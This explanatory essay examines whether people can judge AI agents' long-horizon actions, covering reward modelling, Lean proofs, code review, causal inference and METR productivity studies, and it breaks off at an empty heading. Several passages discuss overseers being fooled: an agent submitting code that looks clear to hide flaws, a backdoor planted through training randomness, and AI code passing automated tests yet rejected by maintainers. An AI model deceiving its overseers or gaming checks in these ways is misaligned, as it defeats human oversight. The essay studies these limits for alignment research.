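# How hard is it to judge the outcomes of long-horizon actions?

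## What does it mean to judge the outcome of a long-horizon action?

A long-horizon action is an action or series of actions whose important results appear months or years later. Doctors take such actions when they prescribe a drug to prevent strokes, as do governments when they change how schools teach reading. Companies are beginning to hand some of them to AI agents, which are programs that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Many plans for training and supervising these agents rest on the premise that, for many tasks, people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the behaviour that leads to it. If this is true of long-horizon actions, people can direct agents more capable than themselves just by rating what the agents achieve. Otherwise, the ratings will come too late to be useful or will reward the wrong things.

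Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of its hiring for two years. The agent writes the job advertisements, searches for candidates, interviews them and decides who gets an offer. When could anyone tell whether it had done well, and how?

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviewed 40 representative works on AI in recruitment and found none that establishes that an AI system can safely make the final hiring decision. The closest experiment, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, but human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. More of them also started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive.

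The recruitment firm in that experiment counted a hire as good if the person started the job and stayed for at least a month, according to Jabarian and Henkel's 2025 version of the paper. That may be a sensible rule for entry-level customer service posts. But a month is too short to judge two years of hiring across a whole company, since someone who stays a month can leave in the fourth month, or stay for a decade and do poor work.

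### Three jobs in one judgement

To judge its hiring agent, the company has to observe what happened, work out what the agent caused, and decide whether that was good on balance. People tend to treat these three tasks as one.

Outcomes are harder to observe when they are delayed. Zhao and Wei follow a candidate through contact, interview, offer, acceptance, start, performance and retention, and they warn against recording an outcome as negative when nobody has observed it yet. On the last day of the two years, the agent's earliest hires have a long record and its latest hires have almost none. Counting the latest hires as failures would understate the agent's success, but leaving them out would mean judging only its early work.

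Even a simple count depends on whom the company includes. In the interviewing experiment, the share of all applicants who were employed for at least a month was 17% higher with the AI interviewer. Among applicants who had accepted an offer, it was 6% higher. Both numbers are correct, but the larger one also reflects the extra offers recruiters made.

To work out what the agent caused, evaluators have to compare the outcome with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action. If the share of new staff who stay for a year rises from 60% to 70% while the agent is in charge, the agent may have chosen better people, or the other large employer in town may have closed, so that staff who would have left had nowhere to go. The records would look the same in either case. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, so evaluators estimate it from a comparison group of similar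 people or places that the action did not reach.

The company also has to specify which counterfactual it means. "Without the agent" could mean the old team of recruiters, a cheaper agent, or no hiring at all, and the agent might look excellent against one and mediocre against another. Jabarian and Henkel compared an AI interviewer with a human interviewer, with both using the same interview guide and human recruiters making the hiring decisions afterwards. Their result is therefore about interviewing, and doesn't show what would happen if the AI made the decisions too.

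Their method, the randomised trial, is the most dependable way to build a comparison group. It assigns people or units to an action or to a comparison group by chance. Because assignment doesn't depend on traits such as a person's talent or an employer's risk of closing, the two groups start out alike on average when there are enough participants, and researchers can credit later differences to the action. Working out how many participants are enough is a large part of the difficulty with slow outcomes. A company with one hiring department can't compare itself with an identical company, but it could randomly assign some vacancies to the agent and others to its recruiters.

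Researchers often report the result of such a comparison as an effect size, which is the difference the action makes divided by how much the outcome normally varies between individuals. They usually measure that variation by the standard deviation (SD). Suppose supervisors score employees out of 100, and the scores have an SD of 10 points. If the agent's hires score 2 points higher on average than the old recruiters' hires would have, the effect size is 0.2 SD. Effect sizes let researchers compare results measured on different scales, such as reading tests and blood pressure.

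The last question is whether what the agent caused was good on balance. In the interviewing experiment, 3.30% of surveyed applicants whom the AI had interviewed reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a human recruiter. But 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and the voice agent had technical trouble in 7% of cases. The firm, its applicants and its recruiters could agree on all these figures and still disagree about how many abandoned interviews a fall in reported discrimination is worth. Over two years, they would also have to weigh wages, lawsuits, the mix of people in the company and the careers of those whom the agent turned away.

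Professional evaluators divide the work in a similar way. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central guidance for officials who evaluate public policy, separates monitoring from impact evaluation. Monitoring tracks whether a programme did what it set out to do and how its measures of success are moving. Impact evaluation estimates how much of the change the programme caused. Value for money evaluation then weighs benefits against costs, because an impact estimate alone doesn't show whether the results justified the spending. These match the three jobs closely but not exactly. The guidance also describes process evaluation, which covers both what took place and why delivery went well or badly.

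The jobs have to be done in order. A company must record something before it can identify the agent's effect on it, and must identify that effect before it can value it. But a company can keep perfect records without knowing what its agent caused, or know exactly what the agent caused and still be unable to agree on whether it was good.

Few organisations wait for the final outcome before judging an action. Most use a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the final outcome. If a company wants several years of good work from an employee, one month's retention is a surrogate. A surrogate lets the company judge sooner, but it requires an assumption about how the early measurement relates to the later result.

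### Task length and consequence delay

In AI research, "long-horizon" usually describes the amount of work in a task. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. This length measures difficulty, and the AI agent often finishes several times faster than the expert. METR built the tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, so even a long task can be scored as soon as the work is done.

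Other definitions also concern the work. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a task's horizon is the smallest number of effective actions that a perfect agent would need, so an easy job is still short if an agent takes 50 actions to do it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) rejects any single step count and considers whether success depends on remembering, tracking dependencies and recovering from mistakes across many interactions. Its running example is an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside the agent's workspace: renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. The damage from a misdirected message could take months to surface, even though sending it takes only a moment.

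Task length is how long the work takes. Consequence delay is the time between an action and the results that determine whether it was good. The two vary independently, so short and long tasks can each have short or long consequence delays.

| | Short consequence delay | Long consequence delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Short task** | A one-line software fix that a test confirms in seconds | A one-minute prescription for a drug meant to prevent heart attacks |
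| **Long task** | A long formal proof that a computer can check | A two-year school reform, or a bridge that has to last a century |

A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a program can check every line. Writing one may take months, but once it is complete, the program can determine whether it is valid, and no later event can change the result. The doctor spends a minute on the prescription, but it may take years to find out whether it spared patients a heart attack. The school reform takes two years of work, followed by a further wait to see how the pupils fare as adults.

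The bridge is harder to place because its consequence delay depends on the question. Engineers can park loaded lorries on it before it opens and learn that day whether it carries the weight. It will take decades to find out whether the steel corrodes and whether enough people cross to justify the cost. Hiring also involves several timescales. A single offer takes the agent minutes, the whole assignment takes two years, and the results continue for as long as the people stay.

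Models can therefore improve on task length without improving on consequence delay. In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer than its earlier ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, linked recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. This method trains models by trial and error and works well where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when someone chooses a new research direction.

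### The premise in reward modelling

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing, and training adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. A video game comes with a score that can serve as the reward, but running a business doesn't. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to create a reward for such tasks. A user gives feedback on what the agent does, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict that feedback. The predictions become the agent's reward, which it uses to learn how to achieve what the user wants.

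The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. The second is that, for many tasks people want solved, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". By "easier", Leike and colleagues meant that evaluation might take less labour, less effort or fewer insights. They also allowed the meaning used in the theory of computation, where an easier problem is one a computer can solve in fewer steps. For example, finding a round trip by road that visits every town on a map exactly once can take an enormous search, while checking a proposed route is quick.

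The claim covers only "many tasks", so a single counterexample does not refute it. Leike and colleagues themselves noted that judging a bare yes or no answer may be no easier than working it out, although they thought judging is easier again if the user also asks for an explanation. The question here is whether long-horizon actions are also exceptions.

Reward modelling depends on the premise because the user only rates outcomes, while the agent works out how to achieve them. This includes credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions produced a later result, such as which moves won a game of Go. Training by demonstration instead requires someone who knows how to do the task nearly as well as anyone can, which tends to hold the agent to roughly human skill. If rating outcomes is easier than doing the task, users can train agents to do things that they could not do themselves.

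Credit assignment is difficult when feedback is rare and late. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research on agents, adds that an agent can finish a task while taking needless risks, which a measure of final success will not penalise. But credit assignment is a smaller problem than working out what the agent caused, because it takes the user's rating as given and spreads it over the agent's steps. In the earlier example, the company's retention rose because a rival employer closed. If the user rates those two years highly, training will reinforce whatever the agent happened to be doing at the time. Credit assignment spares the user from working out which steps mattered, but the user still has to establish whether the agent made any difference.

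Leike and colleagues listed reasons why people may find it difficult to evaluate outcomes directly: the domain may be highly technical, very complex, made up of too many variables, or unfamiliar. They also listed "delayed effects", giving the example of releasing a new gene into an existing ecosystem. They wrote that unaided humans cannot handle such tasks with reward modelling.

Their proposed remedy for every entry on the list is to have AI help with the evaluation. In recursive reward modelling, the user trains an agent on a simpler task, then uses it to help judge a more capable agent, which can help judge the next. For an agent that writes novels, the helpers might summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, so that the user doesn't have to read every draft in full. The scheme works only if each helper's task is simpler and narrower than the task being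 judged, so it relies on the premise at every level.

Everything the user needs to judge a novel is already in the text, where a helper can find it, but the most important facts about the gene don't exist yet when the user has to rate it. Either the user waits for them or the helper forecasts them. For the scheme to work, forecasting what the gene will do to the ecosystem would have to be simpler than designing the gene.

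## When is judging easier than doing?

There are good reasons to believe that judging is easier than doing when the judge can already inspect everything they need. Jan Leike, lead author of the reward modelling proposal, argued for this premise in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which describes OpenAI's plan to build an AI system that does alignment research, meaning research into how to make AI systems do what people intend. The plan relied on the premise because people would leave most of the research to the system and spend their own time evaluating that research.

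Leike went through different areas of life and argued that judging is easier than doing in most of them. Sport is the most intuitive example, since spectators who could never play professionally can tell who is ahead in a football match and who won. Leike thought any game worth watching must be like this, because the audience has to be able to follow it and playing well has to be hard enough for the best players to stand out.

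Shoppers can compare two smartphones much more easily than they could build a better one, whether they are judging memory or how the phone feels in the hand. Leike's exception was nutritional supplements. Buyers would need laboratory equipment to find out what is in the pills, and the market is full of bad ones. Even a simple product can have effects that appear only later. A buyer can tell in the shop that a chair holds their weight, but if it leaves their neck at a bad angle to the screen, the soreness comes later, and they may not connect it with the chair.

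Companies spend far less time appraising employees than the employees spend working. Leike argues that if such brief appraisals were worthless, promotions and firings would be close to random, and companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest. This is a good reason to think that managers learn something from appraisals, but a weaker one to think that they learn about the parts of a job whose results take years to appear. A company can gain from firing people who don't turn up while knowing little about whose decisions will turn out well in five years.

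Leike estimated that an academic paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, counting four reviewers at three hours each. Reviewers still often reach the same decision. In an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, separate committees judged the same papers. By his account, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and this rose to 94% for papers rated highly enough for a talk.

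Committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance, so the 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the submissions, they would agree on 62.5% of them. The real committees still beat that, with about a hundredth of the effort that writing the papers took. But their agreement only shows that they shared a standard at the time. Leike was careful to limit the claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. Judging whether the paper advances human knowledge involves a much longer consequence delay.

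He wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, which would not need to pursue goals over long horizons, so people would not have to supervise it using long-term outcomes in the real world. He expected aligning it to be noticeably easier than aligning an agent that acts in the world like a chief executive. The company's hiring agent is much more like the chief executive than the researcher.

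Leike also left open how much easier evaluation is than doing the task when there is no feedback from the real world. If reviewers can't run a piece of code because they suspect it contains a trap, Leike thought it might be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find the flaw. Anyone who has to rate a long-horizon action before its results arrive is in much the same position.

### Problems that come with a check

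Leike's list also includes formal problems, and for these the premise depends on whether P and NP are different, an open question in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems, such as finding a round trip through every town on a map, for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

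This analogy is flawed because NP, by definition, contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show how many of the problems people care about are in NP.

For some tasks, judging is harder than doing. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Leike's more everyday examples include signing your name, which is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature.

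The same selection effect may apply to the rest of Leike's list. He said that the games people watch are the ones they can follow. Companies also tend to delegate work they can check, so experience with delegation comes mostly from checkable work.

Defenders of the premise have a good answer to the example about programs. If you ask for a program that stops and get one you can't understand, you can send it back and ask for a clearer one. The impossibility result covers every possible program, including absurd borderline cases that nobody has to accept. Delegation depends on whether a cooperative worker can produce something that the judge can recognise as good.

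This answer is weaker when the worker is trying to fool the judge, because a hostile programmer will submit code that looks clear. In Leike's example, someone who controls only the random numbers in a training run can plant a hidden backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will approve the code.

Defenders reply that a second AI could help the judge. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but confirming one that somebody else has pointed out is fairly easy, so the second AI could search while the human confirms. Critics respond that a judge who confirms and fixes a hundred holes still doesn't know whether any remain. That seems right, although a decent chance of getting caught may be enough to make much delegated work worthwhile.

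Long delays before consequences appear weaken both of these defences, even if nobody is hostile. In software, two people who disagree about a security hole can settle it by attacking the program. If a helper warns that a drug will harm some patients' kidneys in eight years, nobody can demonstrate the harm today, so the judge can only compare forecasts. Sending back unclear cases also blocks more good proposals. A regulator who rejected every proposal with unclear long-run effects would never approve the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, including releases that would have done a lot of good.

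### What reliable production requires

Another defence of the premise is that nobody can dependably produce good results without some way to tell them from bad ones. A cook whose soup is good every night is tasting it or measuring the salt. So anyone who can do a task reliably must already be able to evaluate it, and evaluating it can't be harder than doing it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in an essay on automating alignment research, makes the related point that human researchers have to evaluate their own work as they produce it.

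Whether judging is easier than doing depends on what counts as doing. If it only means taking an action, or getting a good result by luck, judging is often far harder. A doctor can prescribe any drug in a minute, and one who tosses a coin to choose between two drugs will pick the better one half the time. Finding out which drug is better might take a trial with thousands of patients and years of follow-up.

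A doctor who consistently picks the better of two drugs, however, must be relying on something that distinguishes them, though it needn't be the doctor's own judgement. Researchers may have run a trial fifteen years ago, and a committee may have turned it into a guideline that the doctor now follows. That evaluation was slow and expensive, and it was finished before the doctor saw any of these patients. The defence therefore holds only in a weaker form. When results are consistently good, someone or something has already sorted good actions of that kind from bad ones, but the person doing the work may not be able to do the sorting.

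Someone may be able to do a task well even when an overseer can't judge it. The person doing the work can stick to options they understand. A programmer, for example, can write only programs that obviously stop, but an overseer has to rate whatever program the agent hands in, even if it's hard to tell whether it stops. A doctor can also choose well by knowing only how a treatment works on average. If a drug prevents one stroke for every 50 patients who take it, the doctor can be right to prescribe it every time without knowing which patients avoided a stroke because of it.

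So judging is no harder than reliable production for someone who has the producer's knowledge and faces the producer's options. For a new kind of action with slow results, that knowledge may not exist yet, because nobody has watched enough earlier cases play out. In that case, nobody can reliably do the task or judge it. This is consistent with the premise, but an overseer can't use the premise there.

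The agent may also have knowledge that its judge lacks. Leike discussed a hypothetical AI system that predicts biological processes very well but can't explain its predictions to people. If it designs a new drug, human experts can't tell whether the drug is safe without running trials, and the trials would miss very slow side effects. The system can in effect evaluate the drug, but its overseers can't access that evaluation. Leike accepted that in this scenario people with AI assistance would be no better at evaluating drugs than the system is at making them, and that recursive reward modelling would work badly unless there was enough margin for error to train on real-world outcomes.

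Leike's answer, which he worked out for code, was to discard any work that comes without evidence. If an agent writes a program that depends on some number being prime and can't show that it is, an assistant points out the gap and the humans discard the program, even if the number is prime. This wastes some good work, which Leike thought might be tolerable in alignment research. It is harder to tolerate with the drug, because the missing evidence is what happens to patients over many years, and every new drug would have to be discarded until those years had passed.

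### Long proofs that a computer can check

The most striking recent cases of long work that can be judged quickly come from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, however, judging it took slow, skilled work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts that several mathematicians had been checking the proof for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair.

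In August 2026, dozens of AI agents running on Anthropic's model Claude rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. They wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. Lean checks the proof as it builds it, so nobody has to read those lines to know that the theorem is true. According to Anthropic's companion document, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a machine with 96 processor cores can build the whole proof from scratch in 5 hours and 52 minutes, about a forty-fifth of the time the agents took to write it.

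The agents evaluated their work often. Before an agent tried to prove an intermediate statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false ones early. One agent realised that it had approved a faulty statement and decided to post a correction. This fits the argument that producing reliable work involves evaluating it, and Lean can check each small step as soon as an agent finishes it.

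A larger project followed in October. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that rewrote the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work uncovered many small errors in the published record and 34 noteworthy problems that the team had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, uses a different route. Human readers had the published articles for decades, so in this case mechanical checking was both faster and stricter.

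Someone still has to trust the checker. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) revealed a bug, since patched, that let Lean accept a bogus proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. Anthropic had also run its proof through an independent reimplementation of Lean's core, and had used another tool to confirm that the theorem was the intended one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, checked the proof for cheating. The Next Web reported that he compiled the code, had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the hundred or so flagged lines. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely. These checks took some expertise, but far less work than writing the proof.

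The theorem will stay true, but how easy the 13 million lines are to maintain depends on what happens later. Every file had passed the checker, but when Anthropic asked Claude to assess its own work, Claude reported that one upgrade of Lean and its main library had changed 26% of the proof files, and that 19% had needed individual repair. About two in five theorem statements in the files repeated a statement in another file word for word.

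### Software after the tests pass

Programmers often run into this. They write automated tests, small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. A test can return a result in seconds. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then decides whether to merge the change into the main version. Once it is merged, every programmer who later works on that part of the code has to deal with any faults in it.

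Passing automated tests is a poor guide to whether a maintainer will accept a code change. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades solutions automatically. They rejected many changes that the automated grader had passed, and for each rejection they had to say whether the change failed at its main job, broke other code or was badly written.

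The same study shows how noisy the maintainers' own judgement is. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%, even though they knew the projects well and didn't have to wait for anything. METR therefore scored the models against that baseline, which is a sensible correction, so a model whose changes won approval 34% of the time would score 50%.

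Judging well at this level also takes a lot of work. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to test whether a maintainer would merge a code change. *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. Their criteria cover whether the change works, the quality of the tests, the style of the code and whether the change sticks to what was asked. Cognition can, however, reuse the tasks and criteria on every new model.

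Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter grading than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files on average, and a solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. At launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the older version, and GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. SWE-2 fell from 50% to 23.9%, which put it more than 21 points behind the leader instead of less than five. Anyone choosing between these models on the old scores would have thought them close. Because the tasks and the grading changed together, we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed to the drops.

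When maintainers merge a change, they are predicting that the project will be better off with it. They can see whether the code is tidy today, but how hard it will be to maintain depends on features nobody has requested yet and on unreleased upgrades to other software. In Cognition's experience with Devin, models struggle to anticipate the long-term consequences of their changes, so humans have to step in.

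A controlled experiment could give part of the answer sooner. Researchers could randomly assign programmers to build a feature with or without AI help, then time other programmers as they extend each version without knowing how it was made. That would measure the first round of upkeep within weeks, but it would provide less evidence about the tenth round, several years later, when the people who wrote the code have left. The figures from the Fermat proof come from one real upgrade with no comparison group, so they can't show whether a human-written proof of the same size would have needed less repair.

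### Research with and without a score

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what Carlsmith calls "number go up" domains, researchers try to improve a clear metric, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text. In ordinary science, researchers ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or what its results mean. But they can test an interpretation with further experiments, and sometimes with mathematics, and Carlsmith thinks their record of telling good work from bad is fairly strong. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, people can evaluate ideas only by thinking and arguing about them, and they continue to disagree.

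Carlsmith is reasonably optimistic about automating empirical alignment research and more worried about conceptual research. He isn't certain that conceptual research will be harder to automate in practice, since current models already seem decent at philosophy and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments.

Carlsmith counts research as conceptual if no empirical test can help before people need to evaluate it. By that standard, a two-year hiring strategy is a conceptual matter on the day the company has to approve it, even though its results will eventually be known. The managers can only think and argue about the plan, so if they have to rate the agent that day, their rating will be about as dependable as their arguments.

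Carlsmith also considers the question "did this business strategy make money?" It has a clear numerical answer in the long run, but training an AI system on such answers is difficult because they are few and each takes a long time to arrive.

One objection is that this overstates the difficulty, because most failures become obvious if people wait. A company with a bad head of marketing eventually notices that it has no new customers. An investor could give an agent some starting capital and promise it a reward for having a billion dollars in the account, to be given only after lawyers and accountants have spent another year looking for wrongdoing. The investor wouldn't need to be especially good at judging business plans. The agent might not need thousands of earlier billion-dollar projects to learn from either, since people reached the moon without practising on other moon landings.

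Reading a bank balance is easy, and for some purposes an investor may not care about much else. But the investor gets only one verdict after several years, when the agent has already made all its decisions. Waiting an extra year before judging reveals only harms that surface within that year. To know how much of the money the agent made, the investor would also have to estimate how much there would have been without it.

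## Why is it hard to tell what an action caused, even after years?

Waiting longer won't give the investor that last figure, because it depends on events that never happened. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986).

One of Holland's examples is a fourth grader who is taught a new year-long arithmetic course and takes a test at the end. Let Y₁ be the child's score after the new course, and Y₀ the score the same child would have got after the standard one. The effect of the course on that child is Y₁ − Y₀. The child can live through the year only once, so one of the two scores is always missing. Testing the child again at 15 would give a later value of Y₁, but the later value of Y₀ would still be missing.

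A good decision can look like a bad one when nobody can see what the alternative would have led to. *Problem of causal inference* describes a patient, Joyce, who gets the standard treatment and lives another four years. With a new kind of surgery, she would have died after one year. Her family might well regret turning down the surgery, and nothing in her medical records could show them that it would have shortened her life.

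People still work out causes all the time. If you flick a switch and the light comes on, you can be fairly sure that the switch did it. Holland pointed out that this relies on assuming the room would have stayed dark if you had left the switch alone, which you would doubt if the light had been flickering beforehand. You also have to assume that the earlier darkness didn't change how the bulb responds. Both assumptions are easy to believe about a room over a few seconds. Over two years, a company changes its staff and products while its competitors open and close, so this reasoning gets weaker as the consequence delay grows.

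The alternative is to study many people. The average of Y₁ − Y₀ across a population equals the average of Y₁ minus the average of Y₀, so a randomised trial can estimate the average effect by measuring Y₁ in one group and Y₀ in another. It can't show what the course did for any one child. For the same reason, an overseer can't use this method to determine directly whether an agent was right to make one large, unusual decision.

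Most organisations use easier methods. The easiest is to compare results before and after the action, which assumes that nothing else affecting the results has changed. This is especially misleading when people act because things have gone badly. Suppose 65% of a company's new staff stay for a year on average, but the figure varies by luck between 55% and 75%. After a 55% year, the company replaces its recruiters with an agent. Retention will probably go up the next year even if the agent hires exactly as the recruiters did, because the bad luck is unlikely to repeat.

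Comparing vacancies the agent filled with those the recruiters filled avoids this problem, but it fails if managers chose which vacancies the agent got. They might have given it the routine ones, where people tend to stay anyway. This is confounding, where something other than the action affects both who receives it and how things turn out. The company could also ask its managers whether the agent helped, but they too have seen only what happened, not what would have happened without the agent.

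### Hormone therapy and the Women's Health Initiative

Confounding can mislead a profession for years. Doctors first prescribed hormones after menopause mainly for symptoms such as hot flushes (Manson, 2013). Then observational studies, in which researchers follow people who have made their own choices, suggested that women who took hormones had 30% to 50% fewer heart attacks and other coronary events. Many doctors began to see hormones as a way to prevent heart disease.

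The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, tested this in a trial. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported the main results. Researchers randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take a daily pill containing estrogen and progestin or a placebo, and planned to follow them for 8.5 years.

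*Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment*, an account of a similar trial in Estonia, reports that in 2000 and 2001 the American trial's monitoring board recommended telling the women that protection against heart disease was no longer likely. The American trial continued because the overall balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain. It stopped in July 2002, when breast cancer risk had crossed a preset limit and the overall harms exceeded the benefits.

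By then the researchers had followed the women for 5.2 years on average. Those taking the hormones had developed coronary heart disease at about a 29% higher rate than those on placebo. They also had more strokes, breast cancers and blood clots in the lungs, but fewer hip fractures and colorectal cancers.

A likely reason for the earlier error is that women who chose to take hormones were healthier to begin with. They may have been richer, or more inclined to exercise and see a doctor. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have recorded.

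No doctor could have corrected the error by watching patients. Suppose 3 in every 1,000 women of this age would develop heart disease each year without the pill. A 29% increase adds less than one case per 1,000 women a year. A doctor with 100 patients on the pill would see about one extra case every eleven years, and couldn't tell it from the cases that would have happened anyway.

Writing a prescription for estrogen plus progestin takes a minute, but finding out whether it was a good idea took ten years from the start of the Women's Health Initiative. The trial cost $260 million in 2012 dollars, or nearly $16,000 for each woman in it, according to *Economic return from the Women's Health Initiative estrogen plus progestin clinical trial* (2014).

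The trial was still worth the money. The study that modelled what happened after American doctors cut back on the combined pill estimated 126,000 fewer breast cancers and 76,000 fewer cases of cardiovascular disease, but 263,000 more fractures, as reported in OBG Management (2014). The low end of its range for the net economic return was $23.1 billion. These estimates also depend on a counterfactual, which the modellers built by extending prescribing trends from before the trial.

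The trial paid for itself because its result applied to a pill that doctors were giving to millions of women. A company's two-year hiring strategy may be the only one of its kind, in which case the company can't spread the cost of judging it over other uses.

Later analyses complicated this conclusion. Most of the women in the trial had started hormones long after menopause, when their risk of heart disease was already raised. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a review of the evidence, describes the resulting "timing hypothesis" that women who start younger, or sooner after menopause, may face different risks. If so, the observational studies and the trial may have disagreed partly because they covered different women.

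They also covered different drugs. The observational studies had mostly looked at estrogen on its own, which the Women's Health Initiative tested in a separate trial of 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials* says that the US National Institutes of Health stopped this trial early too, because estrogen raised the risk of stroke and didn't protect the heart. But *Revisiting Estrogen for the Treatment of Endocrine-Resistant Breast Cancer* reports that breast cancer was still less common among the women who had taken estrogen after follow-up averaging 11.8 years. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* adds that several outcomes showed a significant trend with age. So a trial of this size can show whether a typical woman in it was better off with the pill, and still leave a 52-year-old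 and her doctor unsure whether she would be.

### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

METR tested whether software developers could tell what helped them in their own work, and found that they couldn't. For the study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on projects where they had an average of five years' experience. For each task, the researchers decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI.

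Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut that time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts made less accurate forecasts than the developers, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers a 38% cut.

The tools dated from early 2025, so we can't infer from the slowdown how current models affect programmers. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is the more lasting finding, because they were well placed to judge. They knew the projects well, had done the work themselves, and saw the results with little delay, since the tasks took two hours on average.

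They were also fairly good at predicting how long a task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. They could learn from the many long and short tasks they had seen. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw the difference they were trying to estimate.

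METR has since tried to measure how much newer AI tools help, but this has become harder to do. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

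METR doesn't trust these figures and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Random assignment only works on the people and tasks that enter the study and stay in it, and the missing ones were probably those where AI helped most.

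Surveys avoid that problem but bring back the first one. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They gave lower median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR asked. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier study, gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group.

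Even extensive access to data can still leave a wide range of answers. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to internal performance data, staffing figures and employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. It wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence it had seen had several plausible interpretations.

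### How many people a trial needs

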